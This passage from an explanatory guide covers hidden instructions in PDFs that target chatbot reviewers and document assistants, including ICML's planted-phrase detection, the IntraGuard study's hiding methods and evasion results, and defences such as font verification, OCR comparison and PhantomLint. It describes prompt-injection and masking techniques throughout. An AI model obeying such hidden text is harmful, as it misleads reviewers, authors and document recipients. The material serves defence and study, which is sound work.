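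Random selection protects honest reviewers from chance matches. If a review happens to contain 20 of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among them is less than one in 70 million. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that even one review under Policy A would be wrongly flagged. A person also checked every match, partly to spare reviewers who had found the hidden text and only mentioned it.

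The search found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

ICML's heaviest penalty was to reject papers without further review. It requires authors to nominate one qualified reviewer for each submission, called the reciprocal reviewer, and had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role for an active submission, and ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

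The method catches people who upload the PDF and copy the answer with little editing, so these figures don't measure how many reviewers used a chatbot. If the marker worked in 80% of such cases, ICML missed about 200 similar reviews. It also missed anyone who rewrote the text or removed the marker, and the scheme was public knowledge for almost all of the review period. *IntraGuard* cites a much higher figure for ICLR 2026, where the detection company Pangram classified 21% of reviews as fully machine-written. The two figures aren't comparable because Pangram studied a different conference and based its estimate on the reviews' language.

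#### IntraGuard

*IntraGuard*, whose hiding methods were described earlier, tested a more elaborate version of this idea. Some of its hidden text makes the chatbot refuse or display a warning, and some makes it include chosen phrases in the review. The researchers tested seven chatbot set-ups between January and March 2026, using 120 papers from 12 conferences and journals.

| Hiding method | Refusal or warning | Phrases appeared in the review | Time per paper |
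|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement text in a standard page element | 50% | 54% | 0.25 s |
| Tiny text scattered over the page | 31% | 49% | 0.27 s |
| Layer Cake, aligned with ordinary text | 76% | 84% | 1.02 s |

Results varied widely between chatbots, which the averages don't show. With ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, Layer Cake planted the phrases every time, but with GPT-5.2 it did so in only 42% of cases. Refusals also fell, from 60% to 40%. The researchers found that GPT-5.2 more often recognised the hidden text as malicious. Organisers should therefore expect markers to lose their effect as developers improve their models. Markers also fail with services that read pages only as images.

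The researchers tested 11 ways a reviewer might evade the system, five of which involved cleaning the file. Each hiding method failed completely against a different type of cleaning and mostly withstood the other four. Combining the hiding methods should therefore make cleaning harder.

The remaining six involved what the reviewer tells the chatbot, and four of them had little effect. Asking the chatbot to reword its review removed most planted phrases but did not overcome refusals. Approaching the task gradually over several messages defeated all the hidden instructions. These tests used 12 papers and a single chatbot, on which all three hiding methods had worked well, so they are only a rough guide to how the system would perform with other papers and chatbots.

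When someone's reputation is at stake, the choice of phrases matters more than the detection rate. IntraGuard tested one pair of common expressions that appeared together in about 45 of 90,034 ICLR reviews (0.05%). A committee that relied on that pair alone could accuse dozens of people without good evidence. Longer phrases reduced the rate to 0.00%, and choosing them at random for each paper, as ICML did, further protects against false accusations.

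Hidden markers can also inconvenience honest reviewers. IntraGuard reports that Layer Cake slightly interfered with copying text, so a reviewer who quotes a passage may paste part of the hidden instruction too. A screen reader may read the instruction aloud to a blind reviewer. Organisers should test for both problems and offer an unmarked file to anyone who needs it.

### Whether an author may set a trap

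Authors who hide instructions can argue that, where reviewers may not use language models, the instructions affect only reviewers who are already breaking the rules. Authors also have a real grievance if a chatbot decides whether their work is accepted. Collu and colleagues argue that hidden instructions need not be malicious, because an author might only want to stop a chatbot from writing a review or to prove that it wrote one.

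Lin accepts that a hidden instruction could be a trap but argues that those in the 18 papers aren't. A trap would use a neutral or absurd instruction that exposes the chatbot without helping the author. The instructions on arXiv were requests for praise. If they had worked, the reviewer's violation would have stayed hidden and the author would have gained a better score, which might have hurt another paper's chances. The reviewer's breach doesn't entitle the author to a better score. The trap defence also fails wherever some use of language models is allowed, as under ICML's Policy B or in AAAI's official AI reviews.

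People who condemn the practice disagree on what to call it. Lin prefers "questionable research practice", a category below misconduct, because it describes the act without assuming intent. Severe cases, in which an author demonstrably deceived the editors and changed a decision, could come closer to misconduct. ICLR's 2026 policy classifies the practice as misconduct. That label is easier to defend once a venue has published the rule, since authors can no longer plead ignorance, but it is harder to apply fairly to papers submitted before the rule existed.

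A neutral marker from an author is more defensible than a request for praise, but an author who finds the marker in two reviews may report the negative one and keep quiet about the positive one. An organiser can check all reviews by the same standard, so authors who suspect that a chatbot wrote a review should tell the chair rather than alter the file.

### Whether organisers may hide text from reviewers

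ICML had unusually strong grounds for punishing reviewers. It punished only those who had explicitly agreed not to use language models, and the marker did not change anyone's score. The organisers argue that peer review depends on trust and that clear violations need consequences. Generic detectors of AI-written text would have been a weaker basis for punishment, because they can't establish that the reviewer gave the paper to a model.

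The objections concern people who did nothing wrong. ICML put markers in every submission, so a reviewer under Policy B who used a chatbot as permitted could have received text containing the planted phrases. ICML took no action against these reviewers, but the hidden instruction may still have influenced their work. The rejections also affected co-authors who had no part in the review. A planted phrase in a review proves that a language model received the paper, but the reviewer may have read it too. The organisers say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

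A conference that condemns authors' hidden text and then adds its own may also look hypocritical. The two practices differ in who benefits and who is accountable, but reviewers can recognise that difference only if they know the rules. The IntraGuard paper recommends disclosing the practice in the guidelines for authors and reviewers. A conference can announce that it may mark files and still keep the method secret. The announcement would make evasion somewhat easier, but it would also deter some reviewers from breaking the rule. ICML still caught hundreds of reviewers after its method had become public.

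Organisers who use markers should get agreement to the rule in advance, choose neutral phrases, have a person check each match, and let the reviewer respond before a penalty takes effect. Deleting a suspect review needs less justification than rejecting papers with several authors.

### What a programme chair should do with a suspicious paper

A chair may learn of a hidden instruction from a reviewer, an automated check or a member of the public. The following steps protect the review process and the authors.

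1. **Secure the evidence.** Keep the original upload, its submission time and any earlier versions. Limit access to the few people who need it, and don't paste the paper into an outside chatbot to see what happens.

2. **Find out who added the text.** Compare the file that the reviewer received with the one that the authors uploaded. At a conference that uses markers, a reviewer may discover the organisers' own text and blame the authors. For the same reason, the conference should check submissions before it marks them. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose this order in their design for an editor's trap.

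3. **Establish what the text would do.** A request for praise is more serious than a neutral marker. A paper about these attacks may quote an instruction openly as an example, and an invisible text layer from a scanner may be harmless. The table after this list suggests a response to each finding.

4. **Protect the current decision.** Stop any official AI system from using the extracted text, discard its existing review and produce a new one from a clean copy. Ask the assigned reviewers whether they gave the paper to a language model. If one did so against the rules, handle that as a separate case and find a replacement.

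5. **Ask the authors.** Write to all of them, describe the finding neutrally and set a deadline. Ask who added the text, when and for what purpose. One author may have inserted it without the others' knowledge, or copied a template that already contained it.

6. **Let someone independent decide.** The integrity chair or a small committee should apply the rules that were in force at submission. They don't need to show that the instruction changed a score, because an attempt can violate the rules even if it fails. A high score from a chatbot wouldn't prove success anyway, since many models give high scores without an attack.

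7. **Search the other submissions.** Look for the same text and for hidden text in general, because the arXiv authors appear to have copied from one another. Treat every paper with the same kind of instruction alike, whatever its scores.

8. **Record the outcome and allow an appeal.** State the evidence, the rule and the reason for the penalty. Share names with other venues only if the published policy allows it, and only after the appeal has ended.

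| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The authors hid a request for a favourable review | Reject the paper if the rules allow it, and consider further sanctions for those responsible |
| The authors hid text that blocks a chatbot or makes its review useless | Require a clean file and an explanation; apply a penalty if the rules prohibit all hidden instructions |
| The authors hid a neutral marker | Require a clean file, investigate any review that contains the marker, and apply the published rule on hidden text |
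| The text is a visible example or a harmless scanning layer | Continue the review, with a clean file if software needs one |
| The organisers added the text | Clear the authors, and tell whoever reported it that the authors are not responsible |

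## Checking PDFs before a program reads them

By the time a reviewer reports a hidden instruction, the software has usually read the paper already. A check at upload can block the instruction before then. Operators have four options, from least to most resource-intensive: apply rules to the file's drawing commands, inspect its fonts, compare the extracted text with OCR of the page, or discard the extracted text and use only what OCR or a vision model reads from the page.

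The table shows how each check handles the main hiding methods. "Excludes" means the check keeps the false text from reaching the program but doesn't reveal that it was there.

| Hiding method | Rules for colour, size and position | Font inspection | Comparison with OCR | OCR or vision model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, tiny or off-page text | Catches most | Misses | Catches most | Excludes most |
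| Text under a picture | Catches only if the rule works out what lies on top | Misses | Catches | Excludes |
| Masking font or false ToUnicode table | Misses | Catches | Catches | Excludes |
| Replacement text | Catches if a rule looks for it | Misses | Catches | Excludes |
| Scrambled drawing order | Misses | Misses | Catches if it compares word order | Excludes |
| Near-white text that OCR can read | Catches | Misses | Misses | Passes it on |
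| Content that appears only in another viewer or after a later update | Misses most | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The last three checks draw at least part of the file, which can expose the software doing the drawing to attack. *Processing Dangerous Paths* (2021) found 26 of 28 popular PDF viewers vulnerable to at least one attack. TrueType fonts also contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters and run whenever software draws the text, and Trampert et al. exploit these programs. An operator should therefore draw strangers' files in an isolated process with no network access and strict limits on time and memory.

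### Rules for colour, size and position

A rule-based scanner goes through the drawing commands and keeps track of the current colour, font size, position and drawing mode. It flags text that matches its background, falls outside the page or is too small to read. The scanner has to multiply font size by scale, because a 12-point letter drawn at a scale of 0.01 is 0.12 points high. It also has to check the colour behind the text, because white letters are normal in a dark table heading.

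Liu and Ming wrote a scanner whose rules flag all 25 of their constructions. They wrote the rules for constructions they already knew, so this shows that the rules work as intended but not that they would catch a new method. The ready-made safety filters they tested covered only some kinds of hidden text. A filter for hidden text can't catch replacement text or a false ToUnicode table, because neither hides anything on the page.

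*CrackedPDFs* tests whether a program can learn such rules from examples. It uses 29,322 generated PDFs, of which 9,774 have hidden instructions. The others are clean files or harmless files matched to the infected ones. Detectors that used only the file's structure did poorly at telling an infected file from its harmless match. PromptGuard, a classifier for malicious instructions, missed many of the attacks when given only the extracted text.

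A detector that combined structure and text classified 95.9% of 1,946 files correctly, which leaves about 80 mistakes. It also scored the infected file higher than the harmless one in all 973 pairs, but that result is less useful in practice because an operator has no harmless version of an upload to compare it with. The files were short, artificial documents, and according to the paper, the results don't establish broad robustness. Another detector, which used only word frequencies, scored perfectly but failed the tests for shortcuts, so a perfect score on a generated collection can be a warning sign.

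Another easy check is to run two different extractors and compare their output. This can reveal text in scrambled order, or replacement text that only one extractor uses. It won't catch a mistake that both extractors make.

Some operators may prefer to clean every file instead of inspecting it. Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021), in *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, examined 39,664 PDFs published by security agencies and found sensitive information in 65% of those that someone had tried to clean. ExifTool removed only metadata, such as the author's name. Converting the file with Ghostscript removed much more, but the researchers could not easily determine what remained. They considered Adobe Acrobat the only reliable tool. They cite a US National Security Agency list of eleven categories of hidden content, which includes layers and covered text but not fonts that draw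 the wrong letters, so even a thorough cleaning can leave such fonts in place.

### Drawing each character once

Font verification, the defence that Markwood and colleagues proposed in 2017, checks whether each character looks like the letter that it stands for. It works like this for the earlier page that displays ROAR and extracts as AOAA:

1. List the codes that the document uses in each font. ROAR uses three codes, because the R occurs twice.
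2. Note the character that each code stands for. The extractor returns A, O and A.
3. Draw each code once, using the embedded font. The shapes are R, O and A.
4. Recognise each shape with OCR.
5. Compare the two lists. The first code draws an R but extracts as A, so the check raises an alarm.

The number of drawings depends on how many different characters the document uses, not on its length. Markwood and colleagues give a range of 100 to 2,000 characters for font verification, compared with 50,000 to 75,000 for OCR of a whole document, which is 25 to 750 times fewer, depending on the file. If OCR misreads one character in 500, it makes 100 to 150 mistakes in the whole document but at most about four in the font check, so a person has far fewer alarms to examine.

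Without the first step, this method might not save any work, because checking every character in a large font could take as much work as reading the whole document.

In the second step, an implementer should compare the recognised shape with the output of the extractor used in production. The university's patent, by Liu and colleagues, describes comparing the shape with the character code. That comparison finds nothing wrong with the first character in the ROAR file. Its code is 82, the standard number for R, and the font draws an R, but the extractor returns A. The patent dates from October 2023, and a company that plans to sell such a check should look at its claims.

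#### Look-alike letters

OCR may read the Icelandic letter þ as p while the extractor correctly returns þ, and the mismatch triggers a false alarm. Markwood and colleagues reduce these false alarms by running OCR on fonts in advance and listing the characters it misreads, such as þ as p, ã as a, ɧ as h and Ѡ as W. When the check finds a listed character, it replaces the character's Unicode number with that of the ordinary letter before comparing the two texts.

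The list could also let a student hide copying by putting þ wherever the copied article has p. The font check would accept the þ, and a plagiarism checker would no longer find matching words. Giving the plagiarism checker a version with ordinary letters substituted prevents this, but the same substitution would damage honest text, turning the Portuguese word "pão" into "pao". It is safer to use the substituted version only for matching and keep the original text for everything else.

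Some letters from different alphabets, such as the Cyrillic а and the Latin a, usually look the same, so no recogniser can tell them apart by the image of a single letter. A rule that flags words mixing the two alphabets helps.

#### Three experiments

Markwood and colleagues compared font verification with OCR of the whole document in three experiments:

| What they compared | Files | Masked characters |
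|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as the amount of masking changed | 10 PDFs | 5–20% |
| Detection rate as the document got longer | 10 PDFs of 1–10 pages | 30% |
| Time as the document got longer | 20 PDFs of 1–20 pages | 30% |

The researchers conclude that font verification is more accurate and needs less computation. The computation result follows almost directly from the method, since a longer document mostly repeats characters that the check has already drawn. The accuracy result is plausible, but it rests on few files. The researchers masked all of them themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often the check would wrongly flag an honest author's file.

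The tests also used far more masking than an attacker may need. Changing one digit in a contract alters a tiny fraction of its characters. In a whole-document OCR comparison, OCR errors could easily hide that change, whereas font verification can detect it from a single wrong character shape. For an auditor, this advantage matters more than the speed.

Font verification can't detect replacement text, scrambled text order, or hidden text in a font that draws the right shape for each character. It can also fail when OCR misreads a shape, and an attacker may be able to draw an 8 that people read correctly but OCR reads as 3. Yao Liu, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later led a project to build a toolkit that companies and other organisations could use against more advanced masking. *Creating Content Verification Tools to Protect Document Integrity*, Liu's summary of the project, mentions adversarial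 machine learning but reports no test results.

### The font check in *Noroboto*

Tritium, the legal-software firm that disguised "Maryland" as "Delaware", published a simpler font check with its attack. The company tested the code on only two fonts and develops a product that would use the check, so this is a demonstration rather than an independent evaluation.

The program draws a fixed string of 80 letters and digits in a generous size, runs OCR on the picture and counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. This count is the Levenshtein distance, $d$. With $n$ characters in the string, the score is

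$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{d}{n}$$

Tritium treats any font that scores below 1 as potentially deceptive. A font that swaps the capitals M and D has two wrong characters out of 80, so it scores 1 − 2/80, or 0.975. When tested, Google's Noto font scored exactly 1, and an altered font with M and D swapped scored below 1.

A threshold of 1 leaves no room for OCR mistakes. If the recogniser confuses a capital I with a small l, an honest font fails. The program also has gaps that matter to anyone who copies it:

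- It tests only unaccented letters and digits, so it would miss a font that draws a pound sign as a dollar sign.
- It converts everything to lower case before comparing, so it would miss a font that swaps capitals and small letters.
- If a font file bundles several fonts, it checks only the first one that it can use.
- It looks up shapes through the font's own table. A PDF can have an honest font and a false ToUnicode table, and the program would pass it.

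PDFs often include only the font characters they use, so drawing all 80 can produce blanks or boxes and cause a false alarm. Font verification avoids this by drawing only the codes in the document. Tritium calls its code a simple proof of concept and says it can't guarantee detection.

An even simpler rule can detect Tritium's first attack, which replaced all the text with meaningless characters from Unicode's private-use areas. These are ranges of numbers that have no agreed meaning. A scanner can flag them without drawing anything, although some harmless fonts use them for icons and special symbols.

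### Comparing the extracted text with the page

Comparing the extracted text with OCR of the page doesn't depend on how the attacker hid content. It takes more computation because it needs an image of the page, and the comparison has to allow for OCR mistakes.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reduces the amount of OCR needed by running it only on suspicious passages. The tool divides a document into blocks of text and searches each for phrases similar to any on a list of ten, most of them typical of hidden instructions in papers and job applications. A small language model compares meanings, so the wording does not have to match exactly. If a block looks suspicious, PhantomLint renders the smallest area of the page that contains it as an image, runs OCR on the image, and looks for words that are in the extracted text but not in the OCR output. It reports a hidden instruction only if the missing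 words overlap with the suspicious phrase.

This order also lets the tool ignore openly quoted instructions, because OCR finds them on the page. A paper about prompt injection may contain dozens of them. Before searching, the tool enlarges the page area and turns on every layer so that it can inspect text outside the page or on a hidden layer.

#### PhantomLint's results

Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents from three sources.

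| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PDFs and web pages made for the test, each with a hidden instruction | 26 | Detected all |
| Real documents with a hidden instruction | 113 | Detected all |
| Real documents with a visible instruction | 6 | No alarms |
| Papers accepted at ICML 2025 | 3,257 | Three alarms, all false |

The real documents with hidden instructions included 65 CVs and 42 preprints. Murray found most of them by searching Google for phrases known to appear in hidden instructions, and PhantomLint looks for similar phrases. The perfect detection rate therefore applies to instructions with familiar wording. Both the Google search and PhantomLint might miss instructions that are worded differently.

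The false-alarm rate on accepted papers was 0.092%. This is based on only three alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.27%, which would still be manageable for a conference. Two of the alarms came from non-English letters that the OCR misread, and the third came from very small print.

Murray chose these papers because ICML's organisers had reported hidden instructions among the accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed them. The test measured false alarms, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

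PhantomLint took an average of 68.25 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, checking the 3,257 papers one after another would take about 62 hours, which is acceptable for a conference with a week to spare. More than a minute per paper is too slow for a chatbot whose user is waiting for an answer.

#### What the tool would miss

PhantomLint looks for instructions, so it would not examine a contract whose extracted text says "Delaware" where the page shows "Maryland". Murray reports that PhantomLint detected malicious fonts, but the test font drew every character as a blank. That is closer to invisible text than to a font that shows readers one sentence while programs extract another. The method should catch an instruction that the page displays as a copyright notice, because the displayed and extracted words differ, but Murray didn't test that case.

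The comparison also finds only extra words, those in the extracted text but not on the page. Suppose the page reads "The fee is not refundable" and the extractor returns "The fee is refundable". Every extracted word is on the page, so the comparison finds nothing. Tritium tried this kind of attack by making part of a confidentiality clause unreadable to software. Some assistants, particularly cheaper ones, then gave wrong answers about the clause in a Word document. To catch such omissions, a comparison must also look for words on the page that are missing from the extracted text.

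Word order matters too, since "The buyer pays the seller" and "The seller pays the buyer" contain the same words. Letters can be rearranged in a similar way, so that a page displays ABC but extracts as CAB. A check that counts letters would miss this, but one that compares them in order would find it. Liu and Ming's claim that the rearrangement is invisible to any check based on differences is therefore too broad.

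PhantomLint's published pseudocode returns a result after the first suspicious block, even if that block is harmless. An attacker could evade an implementation that follows it by placing a visible instruction early in the document and hiding the real one later. Murray writes that the tool tests every suspicious block, and a reimplementation should do the same.

For a service that extracts facts, the comparison should cover the whole document. The software should first rejoin words split at line ends and treat joined letters such as ﬁ as separate letters. It can then prioritize differences in numbers, names, dates and words such as "not", because a change in one of these can reverse a decision.

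### Whether reading only the page solves the problem

If a PDF's extracted text can't be trusted, a program can ignore it and run OCR on an image of the page instead. Luo and colleagues call this "one better approach" rather than a complete solution. It prevents most of the attacks in the first table, but it works only if the OCR is accurate, the image matches what people see, and the program reads nothing that people overlook.

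#### Accuracy

Mathematics is difficult for OCR because a symbol's meaning can depend on its position. A program that loses a superscript turns 10⁶ into 106, which still looks plausible. Similarly, it may assign a number in a table to the wrong row. A service that handles technical documents should measure OCR errors on its own files, since an average error rate for ordinary prose would not reveal these mistakes.

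In a scanned PDF, the picture is the original and any text came from earlier OCR. *Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, from the web standards body W3C, recommends adding such text for accessibility. It describes how Acrobat marks words it couldn't recognise with confidence as "OCR suspects", which a person can correct. If nobody corrects them, a later comparison of the text with the picture will find differences that have nothing to do with an attack.

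A scanner's text layer can also set off the quicker checks. *PDF type*, a discussion on the programming site GitHub, points out that the OCR program Tesseract stores this text in a font with no visible letters called GlyphLessFont. An attacker can give a font any name, so the operator shouldn't ignore every font with that one. The operator should check that an image covers the page and that the invisible text matches what OCR finds in the image.

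Documents in other scripts need an OCR model trained on those scripts. A service that uses an English model on an Arabic or Hindi application may replace good extracted text with bad OCR output.

Attackers can also cause OCR mistakes deliberately. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) showed that altered images of text could fool the best deep-learning OCR of the time. Small accents and other marks can also mislead software that reads text from pictures, while a person ignores them. The 2018 result doesn't measure the error rate of current systems, but an attacker who can no longer use the text layer has a reason to alter the picture instead.

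#### The picture and what people see

An operator usually renders the page with one program, while the recipient may open it in another. A malformed file can look different in each, and a layer may appear only on screen or only in print. In the shadow attacks described earlier, Mainka and colleagues used later updates to the file to change what a signed contract displays. An image that looks clean at upload is therefore no evidence that a later version is clean.

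The safest solution is to give people the same page images that the program read. If a manager signs a PDF made from those images, differences between PDF viewers no longer matter. The operator should still keep the original, because converting pages to images removes links, form fields and valid signatures.

Converting pages to pictures for OCR also removes accessibility text, such as a description of a chart for blind readers. A comparison with the visible page may flag this text too, because it differs from the page by design. The operator can keep the descriptions for people who use screen readers without letting the program treat them as part of the document. But someone should check them, since an attacker could use them to give blind readers false information.

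#### Text that only the machine reads

OCR can detect fainter text than people can. Murray found that Tesseract could read letters one brightness level darker than the white page, which nobody would see. Comparing the extracted text with the OCR output doesn't expose these letters, because both contain them. A system that reads only the picture also passes the hidden text to the program.

PhantomLint blurs faint areas before running OCR to make these letters unreadable. The earlier colour rules also help if the letters are stored as text, because the file records their exact shade. If the letters are part of an image, the operator can instead turn every pixel that is almost as bright as the background into background, but too strong a setting would erase pencil marks or pale print that people can read.

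Resolution has a similar effect. A one-point letter is about 4 pixels high when software draws the page at 300 dots per inch, and about 17 pixels at 1,200. At the higher resolution, OCR may read a line of text that a person takes for a speck of dust. An operator should therefore choose the lowest resolution at which OCR reliably reads ordinary footnotes.

#### Page images that get smaller

An A4 page at 300 dots per inch is about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. If a vision model shrinks it to 1,024 pixels on the longer side, the scaling ratio is 3.4, and a bilinear resizer with a kernel width of 2 reads at most 34% of the pixels. At 512 pixels, the ratio is 6.9 and the resizer reads at most 8.5%. At these ratios, an attacker can fill a page with an image prepared for an image-scaling attack.

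The attacker has to guess the resolution at which the operator renders the page, because a different resolution shifts the pixels. Guessing is easier if the operator uses a common setting such as 150 or 300 dots per inch. The defences for resizers described earlier also apply here.

Drawing the page directly at the model's input size avoids a second resizing step, but the PDF renderer still has to shrink any large image embedded in the page. The auditor should therefore run the single-pixel or white-line test on the renderer too. Drawing a whole page at a small size also makes the text hard to read. Cutting the page into overlapping sections and sending each at full resolution keeps the text legible.

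Reading the rendered page is still the best choice when a false fact could do serious harm, as long as the system can't fall back on the extracted text without warning when OCR fails or the file is long. It doesn't protect against visible instructions, which a vision model may follow and ordinary OCR will transcribe for the next model.

### One suspicious file, step by step

Suppose a supplier sends a nine-page contract, and an assistant is to summarise it for the manager who will sign it. The file has 27,000 characters and nine fonts.

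The rules for colour, size and position flag 240 invisible words on page 9 and nothing elsewhere. Page 9 is a scanned certificate, so an invisible text layer is normal there. OCR of the scan returns 233 of the 240 words, and a rubber stamp covers the other seven, so the invisible text is harmless.

One of the nine fonts belongs to this text layer and draws nothing. The other eight use 410 different characters, so font verification needs 410 drawings instead of 27,000. It reports five mismatches. Four are accented letters on the look-alike list. The fifth is a character that extracts as 3 but looks like an 8, in a font the document uses for only two characters.

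The comparison with OCR finds 31 differences outside the scanned page. Twenty-nine involve hyphens and accents. The other two involve the annual fee on pages 4 and 7, which is displayed as €83,000 but extracted as €33,000. A person opens both pages in two different viewers and sees €83,000 each time. The file contains no later updates, so there is no earlier version to compare.

A faulty font could produce a wrong digit, but a font that changes only the fee, in both places it appears, is hard to explain as an accident. The operator can withhold the extracted text without deciding whether the supplier meant to deceive anyone, because the manager would have gotten the wrong price from the summary either way.

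The operator withholds all of it, not just the two figures, because the checks may have missed another change. Instead, the assistant gets OCR text whose numbers, names and dates a person has checked against the page. If the assistant has already produced a summary, the operator deletes it and tells anyone who received it.

### What to quarantine, ask and log

The decision should depend on whether the mismatch could change what the program does, as in Liu and Ming's definition of a material claim.

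| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Differences in hyphens, joined letters or page numbers | Continue, and log the differences |
| Invisible text that matches a scan | Continue with fresh OCR of the scan |
| Gibberish from an unusual font or script | Withhold the extracted text, use the page if OCR is reliable, and otherwise ask for plain text |
| A changed number, name, date or negation | Quarantine the extracted text and have a person check the page |
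| Hidden text addressed to software | Quarantine the extracted text and any output based on it |
| Different pages in different viewers, a suspicious update after signing, or a crash during rendering | Quarantine the whole file |

A file that the checks can't finish should go to a person too. If a timeout counts as a pass, an attacker can get a file through by making it slow to process.

The message to the author should describe the difference without accusing anyone. The operator can ask which software produced the PDF, whether the author knows why the text differs, and which version is correct. Requesting the source document or a plain-text copy also helps. The author's reply doesn't make the original file safe, and any new file has to go through the same checks. For the contract, the operator should confirm the fee with the supplier through a known contact rather than an address given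 in the suspicious file. The organisation decides on any penalty separately, under its own rules.

The log should allow someone else to repeat the check. It needs:

- the original file, its cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does), the sender and the time of upload
- the versions and settings of the extractor, renderer and OCR program, including the resolution
- the page images, both versions of the text and the differences between them
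- the text that the program actually received and anything it produced from it
- the decision, the person who made it and the author's reply.

If the operator also logs harmless mismatches, they can calculate each rule's false-alarm rate and adjust the rule. Access to the log should be limited because the files may be confidential. The log also contains every hidden instruction that the checks caught, so an assistant that summarises security logs could read those instructions too. The operator should store the captured text separately and keep it out of anything that a language model reads automatically.
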